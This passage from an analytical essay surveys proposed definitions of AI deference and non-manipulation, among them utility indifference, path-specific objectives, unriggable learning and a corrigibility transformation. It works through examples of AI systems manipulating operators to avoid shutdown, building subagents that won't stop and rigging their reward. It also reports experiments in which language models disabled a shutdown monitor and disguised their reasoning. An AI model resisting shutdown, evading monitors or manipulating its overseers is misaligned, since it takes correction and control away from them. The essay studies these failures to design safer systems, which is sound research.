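The argument is about what would motivate the AI, not whether a notion's verdicts are right. The pitch relies on social pressure no matter how well anyone can predict the manager, so an auditor could still call it manipulation even if the AI had no use for the word. If Byrnes is right, the problem is mainly one of trainability, because developers would have to give the AI a motive that lasts as its understanding of people changes.

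Some of the people who replied to Byrnes think the ordinary concepts can be repaired. One pointed out that control theory has a well-defined concept similar to "wanting". A system controls for a quantity if it pushes an error signal towards zero, whatever caused it to work that way. Byrnes agreed that such concepts exist. He said he had discussed free will partly so that readers would take seriously the possibility that manipulation has no exact definition. He said the part that matters for AI is his survey of proposed definitions, none of which he finds useful enough.

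Another commenter described deception without mentioning free will. In this description, a speaker tells a listener falsehoods or partial truths, and the listener predictably forms false beliefs and acts on them in a way that serves the speaker's preferences. The description works well as long as the listener's preferences stay the same, but it doesn't cover the pitch, which gives the manager a new preference.

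Byrnes also considers a formal idea from Abram Demski called Vingean agency, which counts someone as an agent, from an observer's point of view, if the observer can predict the result they will reach but not the steps they will take. He objects that someone brainwashed into wanting paperclips still counts as an agent if they carry out an ingenious plan to make them. The repairs suggested so far therefore handle false beliefs better than altered values. The failed attempts he surveys are evidence that a good definition is hard to find, but they can't show that none exists, and Byrnes presents his conclusion as his current guess.

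### An argument that a natural notion exists

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied to a draft of Byrnes's post with an argument for the opposite view:

1. A general intelligence solves hard problems by splitting them into subproblems, which it passes to further solvers of the same kind.
2. One solver could often do better at its own subproblem by overwriting the goals of the others.
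3. If solvers did this all the time, the whole system would be bad at complicated problems.
4. A powerful general intelligence must therefore have some way to keep its parts from manipulating one another.

Wentworth guesses, more speculatively, that different intelligences would converge on the same solution, which would then be a natural definition of non-manipulation. He admits that the argument is frustrating because it leaves the solution unknown. *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?* illustrates the first step with a person who plans to decorate a flat with paintings. They can leave open how to attach the paintings to the wall, because they expect to solve that later without changing much else in the plan.

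Byrnes doubts that human minds contain separate solvers. His example is someone who has ten minutes to dry a wet sweater and wants to look nice that evening. They avoid a hot dryer, which would shrink the sweater, because they keep the evening in the back of their mind while they think about drying. Wentworth replies that the greater risk is the drying task taking attention that other goals need, and that people do lose sight of their purposes this way. Byrnes answers that people notice the failure later and learn from it. He draws the familiar lesson that an AI should keep its supervisor's wishes in mind and drop ideas that would bother the supervisor.

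Another commenter thought Wentworth's point would hold even without separate solvers. Someone who needs to buy food will set a reminder, but doesn't consider making themselves vomit to get hungrier and buy more. Something stops the search for a solution from including every way of manipulating the rest of the person, but nobody in the discussion could say exactly what.

Even if Wentworth is right about the inside of a mind, people differ from solvers. The larger system gives each subproblem a goal, so it is fairly clear what overwriting that goal would mean. The operator who has never asked herself how much risk of a data leak she would accept has no settled preference about that risk for the AI to leave alone. Byrnes similarly argues that an AI that wants only paperclips would protect itself from manipulation just by protecting that goal, whereas people are still finding out what they want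 and object to manipulation partly because it would interfere with that process. Wentworth's argument is therefore some reason to expect a natural notion for fixed goals, and a weaker reason to expect one for goals that are still forming.

### Whether explaining requires manipulating

The argument from helpfulness doesn't depend on extraordinary foresight:

1. The most valuable counsel from an advanced AI would include explanations of things that are true, new and unintuitive.
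2. An AI can't explain such things well unless it cares whether the listener understands, and adjusts its words until he does.
3. What people believe affects what they want.
4. Valuable counsel therefore involves choosing words for effects that reach what the listener wants.
5. A notion that excludes manipulation must forbid choosing words for such effects.

If all five claims were true, no notion could be both non-vacuous and helpful. Byrnes argues for the first four and uses them against the proposal that an AI should have no stake in what people end up wanting. He doesn't claim the fifth, which is needed to extend the objection to every proposal.

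In the manager's case, suppose an AI that doesn't care whether he understands its explanation gets it across with probability 0.3. The explanation is then worth $0.3 \times 0.6 \times 10 = 1.8$, compared with 5.4 for the careful version. Byrnes expects the real loss to be far worse. He thinks the most important use of advanced AI is to find important truths, especially about AI safety, and explain them to people, and that an AI unconcerned with what its listeners end up believing would give them incomprehensible or useless answers.

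The persuasion experiments hint at the same trade-off. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AIs to short, slow messages, the AIs were less persuasive. Participants also rated the AIs' arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, each by about 11.8 points out of 100. But people's reports of learning are a poor measure of counsel, because feeling that one had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

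#### Plans and values

Max Harms, who has proposed a formal version of corrigibility, thinks the link between beliefs and wants is looser than Byrnes suggested. Harms once learned while driving home that an accident had closed the road, so he took a detour. The news changed his plan but not how he judged outcomes, since he still wanted to get home. By contrast, an AI that told him intense stories about pigs suffering might change how much he cared about pigs, which is the kind of influence he wants to prevent. Byrnes then added a note that he might have overstated how readily facts change what a person wants.

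Under this distinction, the careful explanation is harmless because it changes only what the manager believes about the project, whereas the pitch changes how he values a flawed launch. The distinction helps less with the operator who decides to finish a medical trial once she learns how many patients depend on it. She may have cared about the patients all along and discovered a reason to act, or she may have come to care more. Harms himself worries about an AI that warps his values by telling him a series of facts.

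#### Aiming at understanding

Another reply is that the AI does have to care about something in the listener's head, but that this can be limited to understanding. One of Byrnes's commenters suggests an AI that works to make people fully understand its evidence and arguments, without trying to control what they conclude. If they understand an argument and still dismiss it because of some bias, the AI doesn't try to change their minds.

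Such an adviser would explain the project to the manager with equal care whether it was sound or flawed. Uneven care would be another way to steer his decision. An AI that favoured halting could explain a sound project so carelessly that he had only a 0.3 probability of understanding it. The overall probability that he launched would then be $0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.18$ instead of 0.54, although everything he had read was true. An auditor with records of many projects could look for this difference.

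This seems the most promising answer to the argument from helpfulness. It permits the explanation and its full 5.4, and it excludes the pitch, which doesn't improve the manager's understanding. It also shows why the fifth step fails. Words chosen for their effect on understanding may also change what someone wants, but a notion of deference can treat that side effect differently from a change the words were chosen to produce.

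AIs that are sincerely wrong pose a difficulty. Another commenter observed that a well-meaning believer in a conspiracy theory also wants listeners to understand, and can't tell by introspection that he differs from someone explaining the truth. Understanding and agreement are also hard to separate in moral questions, where people sometimes mistake disagreement for a failure to understand. An AI that made this mistake would keep explaining until the listener agreed.

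#### Answering only what people ask

A stricter proposal in the same discussion lets AIs influence beliefs only in certain permitted ways, mostly on questions that people have asked and without regard to the consequences of the answers. An AI helping a company write the document that governs its models' behaviour could explain the relevant considerations, but could not frame them to get a different document. If it judged that the default reading might lead to a worse document, it could explain why in an open note, with arguments that a human could follow.

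Without the provision for open notes, an AI that knew of a flaw the manager never asked about would have to keep quiet. Even with the provision, the proposal gives up some helpfulness to make manipulation less likely, and the loss would be greatest where people don't know what to ask. Its author concedes some of what Byrnes fears about low-quality help, but thinks that good answers to the questions people do ask would help a great deal.

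### Whether the line has to be exact

Non-vacuity only requires a notion of deference to exclude clear cases of manipulation. Both arguments for a conflict are more convincing if the notion must also draw an exact boundary between counsel and manipulation. One of Byrnes's commenters accepts that no sharp line exists but thinks people could draw one well enough by telling the AI not to do anything they would consider manipulation and to tell them about borderline cases. For example, an AI with a mild fondness for pink ponies might tell a person that it plans to keep describing futures full of ponies in attractive terms. The person could accept this or call it manipulative and forbid it. The commenter expects this approach to lead to a future that people like a lot, though not exactly the one they would most want.

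Another commenter objected that the AI could steer the person away from asking the question that would expose it, arrange for someone else to ask, or act so that the honest answer sounded harmless. A fixed manipulation detector might miss all of these if the AI searches for behaviour that both passes the detector and produces ponies. The first commenter replied that an AI that sincerely wanted to follow the instruction would use its full intelligence to detect manipulation, and would have no reason to look for ways around it.

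They disagree mainly about what motivates the AI. If following the instruction outweighs its other goals, a vague boundary may be enough, because the AI will ask about unclear cases. If it has a strong competing goal, every unclear case is a chance to pursue that goal, and a more capable AI will find more of them. Byrnes expects the AIs he studies to have such competing goals and thinks they probably need some, since people who solve hard problems tend to care directly about the result. A vague boundary is therefore compatible with non-vacuity and helpfulness, but robustness to capability then depends on which goals the AI learns, and developers have no established training signal for that.

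### What an impossibility theorem would have to assume

A theorem that the four requirements conflict would have to cover every notion of deference, including those that nobody has thought of yet. Treat a notion $D$ as a rule that gives a verdict on each AI policy $\pi$ in each situation $s$. The theorem would then need a formal version of each requirement:

- For non-vacuity, a set of clear manipulations that every acceptable $D$ must exclude. Someone would have to specify this set in advance, without using $D$.
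- For helpfulness, a minimum value of permitted counsel. For example, the best policy that $D$ permits might have to achieve at least 90% of the value of the best honest explanation, which for the manager would be 4.86 out of 5.4.
- For capability-robustness, a series of AIs with better predictions and more options, all judged by the same $D$.
- For trainability, a description of the data that developers can collect, and a rule that rewards may depend only on those data.

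The theorem would also need assumptions about how far framing can move people and whether they have settled values before the AI speaks to them. A conflict is easier to prove if true messages can move people from one end of the scale to the other, as in the first version of the framing calculation. If framing can move them only a little, an AI that exploits it fully still gains little. Without an assumption about settled values, it isn't clear what a correct verdict would be.

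Part of such a proof is easy. Suppose that two policies produce the same data in every situation that developers can observe, and $D$ permits only one of them. No reward calculated from that data can be higher for the permitted policy. For instance, two AIs might always send the manager the same true summary during training, one because it is the clearest and the other because it is the most likely to win his approval. They would behave differently only in a later case where the clearest summary wasn't the most likely to win his approval.

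But this doesn't show that the requirements conflict. Developers might find the case where the two AIs differ and add it to the data. A proof would have to show that, for every acceptable notion, there is some such pair that couldn't be distinguished even with all the data anyone could feasibly collect. Even then, training might favour the permitted policy for a reason other than reward, for example because it was simpler to learn, so the proof would also need assumptions about the training algorithm.

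As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof that the four requirements cannot all be met at once. Existing formal results are much narrower. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, but a ninth could still work. Carey and Everitt's theorems do not limit what training data can reveal.

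## Judging notions that make the AI indifferent to the person's choice

Manipulating someone into a decision is pointless if the decision makes no difference to the manipulator. Several proposals for AI rely on this. They change the reward so that the AI gains nothing by steering a particular decision, without defining manipulation or listing forbidden methods. On this notion, an AI is deferential if it obeys the decision and has no incentive to influence it.

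### Compensating the AI for a shutdown

Suppose an AI gets a reward of 10 for finishing a task and 0 if its operator shuts it down first. If the AI doesn't try to influence her, she shuts it down with probability 0.5, so its expected reward is 5. Spending time reassuring her lowers the reward for the task to 9 but cuts the probability of shutdown to 0.1, which raises the expected reward to $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$. The AI therefore has an incentive to reassure her whether or not she has reason to worry.

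Armstrong proposed a remedy called utility indifference in 2010, and adapted it to agents that can change their values in *Motivated Value Selection* (2015). The AI receives compensation for whatever a shutdown costs it. Let $H = 1$ if the operator lets the AI continue and $H = 0$ if she asks for shutdown. The AI has a normal reward $R^N$ for its task, and a shutdown reward $R^S$, which is 0 if it shuts down when told to and negative if it doesn't. In the version that Carey and Everitt analyse, the compensation for a policy $\pi$ is

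$$f(\pi) = E^\pi[R^N \mid H=1] - E^\pi[R^S \mid H=0].$$

The AI gets this in addition to $R^S$ if she asks for shutdown, so its expected total is

$$P(H{=}1)\,E^\pi[R^N \mid H{=}1] + P(H{=}0)\,\big(E^\pi[R^S \mid H{=}0] + f(\pi)\big) = E^\pi[R^N \mid H{=}1].$$

Whatever the probability of a press, the AI now expects 10 if it leaves the operator alone and 9 if it reassures her, so it leaves her alone. The compensation depends only on what the AI did before the press, so it can't earn more afterwards by ignoring her.

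The reward for a shutdown has to be the right size. With a fixed reward of 5, the AI would still do better to reassure her (8.6 against 7.5), and with a fixed reward of 20 it would do better to provoke her into pressing the button (20 against 15). *Absolutist AI* (2023), which proposes giving AIs duties instead, describes this balancing as nearly impossible. The formula bases the reward on the AI's own expectations instead, but it matters when the AI forms them. Carey's earlier paper *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a naive version in which the reward equals whatever the AI would expect to get once it has reached the button. If the AI expects 5 from the route past the button and 10 from a detour, a reward of 5 at the button doesn't stop it from taking the detour.

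Even the correct formula gives the AI a reason to influence the operator. It uses the AI's expected reward *given* that she doesn't press, and her not pressing can be evidence that the task is going well. Suppose the AI gets 10 if a project succeeds, which has probability 0.6, and 0 otherwise. If her decision doesn't depend on how the project is going, the AI's total is 6. If the AI can arrange for her to press exactly when the project is failing, its total is 10. This might lead it to give her a useful warning, but it would gain just as much from getting her to shut down a sound project that had merely been unlucky.

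Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, list "effective disbelief" among the aims of such methods, meaning that the agent behaves as if some event could never happen. Before the person decides whether to press the button, an AI with utility indifference plans as if nobody ever will, so it doesn't prepare for a press. Carey and Everitt point out that such an AI may neglect equipment needed only for shutdown, or build subagents that won't stop.

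### Treating the instruction as if it came from outside

Jessica Taylor's 2016 post *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* examines a variant that deals with the missing preparation. A hidden device is attached to the button. With a very small probability $\epsilon$ it holds the button up, with the same probability it pushes the button down, and otherwise it does nothing. The AI's reward counts only in the two rare cases where the device acts. In those cases the operator can't affect the button, so the AI has no reason to push the button or to stop her from pushing it, but it does have a reason to prepare for both outcomes.

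Carey and Everitt write the same idea, which they call causal indifference, without the device. The AI maximises

$$E^\pi[R^N \mid \mathrm{do}(H=1)] + E^\pi[R^S \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)],$$

where $\mathrm{do}(H=1)$ means that something outside the model sets the instruction to "continue". An instruction set in this way carries no news about the project, which removes the AI's reason to time the press. The second term gives it a reason to stay able to shut down, and therefore not to build subagents that won't stop.

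Taylor's post describes two faults. The first is that the AI would make bad bets. In the cases it cares about, the button moves independently of the operator's hand, so the AI would accept a bet that the button will stay up when she pushes it, and would nearly always lose. The second fault matters more for deference. In some of the cases the AI cares about, the operator pushes the button, the device holds it up, and people then try to stop the AI by other means, such as bombs. Because this would interfere with its task, the AI gains by making sure in advance that people won't resist, for example by manipulating them psychologically. The method therefore removes the AI's incentive to influence whether the operator pushes the button, but not its incentive to influence what people do afterwards.

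Neither method rewards the AI for keeping the operator informed. Suppose the AI notices a fault that endangers bystanders but doesn't affect its own reward, and the effort of explaining the fault would reduce its reward from 10 to 9.9. It would not tell her. It wouldn't hide the fault either, because that would also take effort. Carey and Everitt prove that both methods can meet versions of their standard for control, but the proofs assume that an indifferent AI leaves the operator able to ask for shutdown whenever shutdown would be better. If the operator depends on the AI for information, that assumption includes most of what a designer would want to prove.

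### Ignoring value that flows through the person

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends indifference from a shutdown button, which involves one decision with two outcomes, to a person's tastes and beliefs, which affect many decisions. The paper calls a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. Designers draw a causal graph of how the AI's action leads to reward, and cut the paths that run through the delicate part. If $Z$ is the delicate part and $\bar a$ is a default action, the AI then scores action $a$ by the reward it would bring if $Z$ developed as it would have under $\bar a$.

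A simple example of a path-specific objective involves an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1. The short route gives 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. An agent with a path-specific objective values each route as if the person will stay where they are, so it takes the long one. If it knocks the person into the river by accident, it then takes the short route, because it adapts to changes in the delicate part of the environment, here the person's position, without trying to cause them.

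In the manager's case, suppose the AI's reward is the value of the outcome to him, and the delicate part is how much he values a flawed launch. The pitch works only by changing that value. If the value is held at −20, he would halt after the pitch as he does after silence, so the pitch scores 0. The explanation works through his beliefs about the project, so it still scores its full 5.4. Both scores are right, and this AI does have a reason to inform him.

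But the verdict depends on what the designer treats as delicate. If the person's beliefs are delicate too, the explanation also scores 0, and the AI has no reason to give it. If they aren't, the AI can still gain by changing his beliefs, whether honestly or by deception. An AI that earned 1 for every launch would expect 0.54 from the careful explanation and 1 from a convincing lie that the project was sound. Farquhar and colleagues describe the choice of what to treat as delicate as a complicated ethical decision. The method can enforce a distinction between counsel and manipulation only if the designer supplies one.

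### Learning that the learner cannot steer

The methods so far deal with an AI whose goal is fixed until someone intervenes. Many designs instead let the AI learn its goal from people as it works, so it routinely accepts corrections. Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) warns that this gives the AI an incentive to manipulate people into corrections that make its goal easier to achieve.

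*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that would prevent this. A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent's actions can't change the reward function it will end up with on average, across everything that might happen. It is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world fix the reward function, or at least its probabilities, independently of the agent, so the agent can only discover it.

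Their main example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker, which is worth 10, or a doctor, which is worth 1, and adopts the answer as a goal. If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, the process is riggable, since the child picks the goal by picking the parent. The child would ask the mother even if that lowered the reward by 1 under either goal, because $10 - 1$ is still more than the 1 from asking the father. If the parents are certain to agree, the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable, because asking either parent gives the same average. The choice of parent can still change the answer, though.

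Unriggability is too weak. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is normally rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if its side loses. The probability that it ends up rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps. An AI could similarly arrange for an operator to approve the proposals that suit it and reject the others, while leaving her overall approval rate at 50%. An auditor who checked only that rate would not detect the manipulation.

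Armstrong and colleagues tested agents on a small grid where the mother's answer counted as correct. When both parents would say "doctor", an agent with a riggable process avoided asking and went for the banker's money. It expected to score 4.9 by its own count but scored −0.1 by the correct goal, when it could have scored 0.9. When the parents' answers were independent, the agent asked the father because he stood closer. It averaged 2.45 by the mother's standard, while an uninfluenceable agent averaged 5.0.

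They also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose an agent's goal is whatever someone writes on a note an hour from now. The agent can then set its own goal by writing the note itself. Defining the goal as what that person *would have* written had nobody switched the agent on prevents this, because a note the agent writes would no longer affect the goal.

But then nothing the person learns from the AI can change the goal. An operator might plan to cancel a medical trial, then change her mind when the AI tells her how many patients depend on it. The goal would still follow the "cancel" she would have written in the envelope. Armstrong and colleagues accept that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would have to settle a great deal in advance. That is a serious problem for a notion of deference, which is supposed to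 let people correct the AI later.

### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, tries to keep later correction possible without giving the AI a reason to resist or seek it. The definition covers *updates*, which are changes to the AI's goal, including shutdown, that people send through designated channels. A goal is corrigible if guaranteeing that it would survive such updates never changes which actions are best. An AI that reassures its operator to avoid an update fails this definition, because it would stop reassuring the operator if it knew that its goal would survive an update.

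The construction starts from almost any goal and has three steps:

1. The AI becomes myopic, meaning that it maximises only the reward for its current action. That reward is a prediction of how well the action would serve the original goal in the long run, so the AI still acts sensibly but has no stake in keeping its goal.
2. Each action includes a choice to accept or refuse any update that arrives, and refusing costs nothing. Any expensive way of preventing updates is now a waste.
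3. The AI gets the reward that the action would have earned with refusal, whether or not it refuses, and a small bonus $\delta$ if it accepts.

If $a_0$ is an action combined with refusal and $a_1$ is the same action combined with acceptance, the new reward is

$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbb{1}[i = 1],$$

where $Q_G(s, a_0)$ is the predicted long-run reward under the original goal $G$, starting from state $s$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[i=1]$ is 1 if the AI accepts and 0 if it refuses. With the numbers from the shutdown example and $\delta = 1$, the values are:

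| What the AI does | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the operator alone, refuses shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Leaves her alone, accepts shutdown | 5 | 11 |
| Reassures her, refuses shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Reassures her, accepts shutdown | 8.1 | 10 |

The AI with the original goal and the transformed AI both leave her alone, but only the transformed AI stops when she asks.

Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible for any original goal that places no intrinsic value on the AI's own goal, and that the AI loses no performance before the first update request. The performance result assumes that an action has the same effects whichever goal the AI has. This could fail if people treat a corrigible AI differently, but Hudson expects them to be more cooperative. Hudson also shows that no other corrigible goal would serve the original goal better if that goal were sure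 to survive. The AI has no incentive to tamper with its reward, because it receives the reward after choosing an action and before carrying it out. An extended version covers subagents by penalising actions that create incorrigible ones, but someone has to identify those actions first.

Hudson ran two experiments in grid worlds. In the first, agents had to cross a tile that sent a shutdown signal 90% of the time. Over 64 training runs, transformed agents accepted shutdown in 89% and 92% of runs in the two relevant set-ups, and no other training method got above 10%. Agents that couldn't refuse learned to disable the signal beforehand in 63% and 80% of runs, consistent with the theory. In the second experiment, picking certain supervised fruit triggered an update. Transformed agents accepted 95–98% of updates and ordinary agents about 5%. Agents that couldn't refuse mostly avoided the supervised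 fruit.

A third experiment tested three language models on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, with a monitor that would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When the models were told to pass the tests without getting caught, and told how to disable the monitor, they disabled it 73.4% of the time. With a prompt describing the transformed goal, they disabled it 1.0% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the second prompt included an instruction to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor", so the result may mostly reflect obedience to an explicit instruction. The models still cheated in 92% of cases, which is consistent with the theory, since the transformation doesn't change the original goal.

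The guarantee covers only designated channels. In the first grid world, the intended behaviour included disabling a second shutdown tile that was not a designated channel. If the official button is the only designated channel, the AI keeps its full incentive to talk an operator out of unplugging it. Taylor's second problem also seems to return here. The reward depends on a prediction of what would happen if the AI refused an update, and people may turn to other means when an AI refuses their requests. An action that pacified them in advance would then score higher, even though the AI is going to accept the update.

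### How the family does on the four tests

Indifference excludes the pitch if the AI's only reason to give it is the decision it produces. That rules out many clear cases of manipulation, so the notion isn't vacuous. But it doesn't rule out influence that the AI has no incentive to exert. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulated recommender system with ten types of user, treating users' preferences as delicate. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy, but the drift continued because users in the simulation come to like whatever they see. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and an accurate recommender causes more because it keeps showing people the same topics.

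Indifference is therefore only safe if the person is what Farquhar and colleagues call *stable*, meaning that unmotivated influence is unlikely to harm them. They think political preferences might be fairly stable, because people already withstand pressure from many directions. In their example of an unstable case, the content a user finds most interesting would also happen to radicalise them. Nobody has a way to prove stability in general, and someone who is still working out what they want is probably less stable than someone who already knows.

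On helpfulness, these notions permit the explanation but mostly give the AI no reason to provide it. Hudson would add informing people to the original goal before transforming it. Byrnes argues that explaining something difficult requires a stake in being understood, which suggests that the reward for informing people would have to depend on what they end up understanding. Designers would then need to separate understanding from agreement, which indifference was supposed to make unnecessary. Carey and Everitt mention that separate AI advisers could instead debate a plan's merits for the operator. This could work, but the advisers would need their own notion of deference.

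Indifference helps most with robustness to capability. A list of forbidden tricks becomes outdated as the AI finds new ones, whereas an AI that gains nothing from a decision has no reason to use any of them. This only works if the incentive is exactly zero. If 99 wordings of a report serve the task equally well and the AI doesn't care which way the operator decides, it has no reason to pick the most persuasive. But if operators who approve also answer its questions slightly faster, that small advantage would break the tie, and an AI that could predict the operator's reactions would choose the wording most likely to win approval. Hudson acknowledges a related gap, which is that the transformation doesn't discourage effortless ways of preventing updates. An AI can put the favourable facts first without any extra effort, though disabling a button usually takes some.

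Some of these notions are easier to train than others. A path-specific objective needs a causal model of the person, and Farquhar and colleagues note that beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't reveal the effects it relies on. Designers would therefore need a simulation or further assumptions, and they would have to observe things like beliefs at least partly. For a recommender, they can use a rough substitute, such as holding preferences at their starting values. But nobody has a simulation good enough to show what a person would have come to want after a different open conversation with an adviser.

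Hudson's method needs only a prediction of the reward the AI would get if it refused updates, which a second output of the same neural network can learn. To supply the data, Hudson suggests that a choice to accept should take effect only some of the time during training, so that the network also learns from what follows a refusal. This is easy on a grid, but with real operators, developers would have to let the AI disregard some of the operators' requests, presumably in a sandbox. Hudson's three experiments are evidence that developers can train an AI to leave a button or a monitor alone. None of them included a person whose mind the AI could change, so the harder case of an operator it can talk to remains untested.

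## Judging notions that compare the person with an uninfluenced baseline

An AI can change what someone wants even when its objective gives it no incentive to, as the recommender that Farquhar and colleagues simulated did with its users' tastes. Another family of notions therefore looks at the person instead of the AI's incentives. These notions compare her beliefs or values after dealing with the AI to a baseline free of the AI's influence, and count some departures from it as manipulation. What they count as manipulation depends mostly on which baseline we choose.

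### What the person would value if the AI did nothing

The simplest baseline is the null policy, in which the AI does nothing. Harms used it in his formal version of corrigibility in 2024, which scores an AI's policy $\pi$ by

$$\text{corrigibility}(\pi) = \text{empowerment}(\pi) \times \text{sim}\big(P(V \mid \pi),\, P(V \mid \pi_0)\big).$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the null policy and $V$ is the person's values. $P(V \mid \pi)$ gives the probability of each set of values she might hold if the AI follows $\pi$. The similarity term is 1 if these probabilities are the same under the AI's policy as under inaction, and approaches 0 as the two distributions diverge. The other factor measures how much the AI adds to the person's power. That factor has its own faults, which led Harms to abandon the formula, but the comparison with inaction can be judged separately.

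Harms suggests $e^{-D}$ as a measure of similarity, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose that the manager, left alone, would go on dreading flawed launches with probability 0.99 and come to like them with probability 0.01. The pitch raises the second probability to 0.9. Then

$$D = 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.01} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.99} \approx 3.82,$$

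and the similarity is about 0.02. The careful explanation leaves his values alone and scores 1, so both verdicts are right. A plain lie about the project would also score 1, because it changes what he believes and not what he values. The power factor would have to catch that.

Harms distinguishes plans from values, and the penalty covers only influence on values. He explained under Byrnes's post that an AI may tell him a shop is closed, which changes his plans, but may not use harrowing stories to make him care more about pigs. The only exception is that it may tell the stories to counteract some other pressure, if this brings his values closer to what they would have been had the AI done nothing.

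The formula also penalizes changes that a person wants. Suppose the manager suspects that he is too timid and asks the AI to help him work out whether he should mind failure less. After a month of reading and argument, he has a 0.9 probability of liking flawed launches, as he did after the pitch. The similarity is again 0.02, because the formula doesn't account for his request or for how his values changed. In the passage that Byrnes quotes, Harms admits that the penalty would discourage an AI from something as harmless as talking about the history of philosophy. He offered the penalty as a stopgap because he knew of nothing better.

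The penalty also goes wrong when someone else is manipulating the manager. Suppose a consultant is about to give the manager the same pitch, and will succeed with probability 0.9 unless the AI warns the manager. If the AI does nothing, the manager will probably come to like flawed launches. Doing nothing gets a similarity score of 1, while a warning that keeps that probability at 0.01 gets only about 0.11. If the AI's presence happened to scare the consultant off, the AI could raise its score by giving the pitch itself.

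Harms accepts that the formula blocks this kind of protection. He suggests comparing each action with a version of the AI that freezes only for a moment, which would let the AI build defences for the manager on request. But then a hundred messages could each score 0.99 and still leave the manager far from where he began. The longer comparison also gives an odd result for an AI that people already rely on. If it stopped acting, they would presumably replace it, and its successor might change their values too. The AI would then score well by doing to them whatever it expects its replacement would do.

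### What the person would conclude after ideal reflection

Ideal reflection could allow both the month of reading and the warning. In the version Byrnes considers, an AI counsels someone if it pushes them towards what an idealised copy of them would conclude, and manipulates them if it pushes them away from that conclusion.

This version depends only on the direction of the influence. Suppose the manager's idealised copy would come to value a flawed launch at +5. The pitch, which shames him into the same view, would then count as counsel. We can fix this by requiring that the copy also endorse the method, which excludes the pitch again.

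A harder problem is whether this is still deference. Byrnes asks whether such an AI would be corrigible right now, and there is good reason to worry that it wouldn't be. Suppose an operator reaches for the shutdown button, and the AI predicts that her idealised copy would leave it running. Talking her out of pressing the button could then count as counsel rather than manipulation. The AI would be deferring to a person who doesn't exist, and the operator has no way to check its prediction. Byrnes wonders whether ideal reflection defines manipulation at all, or is a different goal for AI, closer to learning a person's values and acting on them.

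Byrnes also doubts that reflection has a definite result. Someone with infinite time to reflect might go crazy, in which case we would need a rule for when to stop. Even a definite result would not always be good, because he isn't sure what fraction of people would end up with true beliefs. If reflection only took someone deeper into a conspiracy theory, a notion that used this result as its baseline would count an AI that corrected them as manipulative.

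One commenter thinks that people's desires contradict each other and don't extrapolate to anything coherent. Another compares the AI to a translator who takes a busload of strangers around Italy. The country is large and the trip is short, so there may be no true itinerary for the translator to discover. The manager's reflection may likewise have no single correct endpoint. He may end up bold if he starts with the memoirs of successful founders, and cautious if he starts with accounts of bankruptcies. If 55 of 100 idealised copies of him end up bold and 45 cautious, the notion can't be used to judge a push in either direction until someone says how to combine their conclusions.

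A third participant in the same discussion accepts that reflection is underspecified and could have many outcomes, but regards this as a limit on any attempt to idealise people's values, with or without AI. That seems right, but an AI makes the problem more pressing because it may be able to choose which outcome a person's reflection reaches. The same participant would let AIs help a reflecting person only with some factual questions, which would give them less opportunity to choose the outcome.

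### What all the people she could become would think on average

One person could develop in many ways, so we might average over the people she could become. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies how to get an AI to report things it knows that people can't see on their cameras. An appendix assumes that this works for plain factual questions and sketches how such an AI could act on people's behalf. A person judges only the next 24 hours, for instance whether she will be fed and safe, and picks the possible next-day self she would most like to hand her decisions to. That self picks another, and so on for a long time. The AI then chooses the action it predicts the last self would like.

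Such a chain fails if someone changes her in a way that looks harmless from one day to the next. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible designs a ten-second advertisement. Five years after watching it, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes her time to making them. She can look back over her deliberation and find nothing wrong, so asking whether she approves of how things went will not reveal the manipulation.

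The proposed remedy relies on manipulative advertisements being rare, because somebody has to select them very carefully from many alternatives. It doesn't require anyone to recognise the advertisement as manipulative. Before she watches anything, the viewer doesn't much care which advertisement she will see. Suppose she might see any of 1,000, and only one would make her rate a paperclip future at +100, while the others would leave her rating it at −100. The average over all her possible selves is −99.8, so the AI should not help bring that future about, whichever advertisement she actually saw.

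A commenter under Byrnes's post restates the idea, with low confidence, as a rule for choosing actions: the AI takes an action only if the future selves that all its available actions would produce like that action on aggregate. In the simplest version, which takes a weighted average, action $A$ scores

$$\sum_a w(a)\, u_a(A),$$

where $u_a(A)$ is how much the self produced by action $a$ likes $A$, and $w(a)$ is the weight on that self.

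The pitch is worth −2 to a cautious manager and +8 to a bold one. If the actions that would make him bold have total weight $w$, the pitch scores $-2(1-w) + 8w$. Silence scores 0, so the rule prefers it to the pitch when $w$ is less than 0.2. If silence and the pitch were the only options and had equal weight, the rule would choose the pitch. With the explanation also available, the rule would choose the explanation, since it is worth 5.4 to every version of him.

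#### Cats, dogs and the prior

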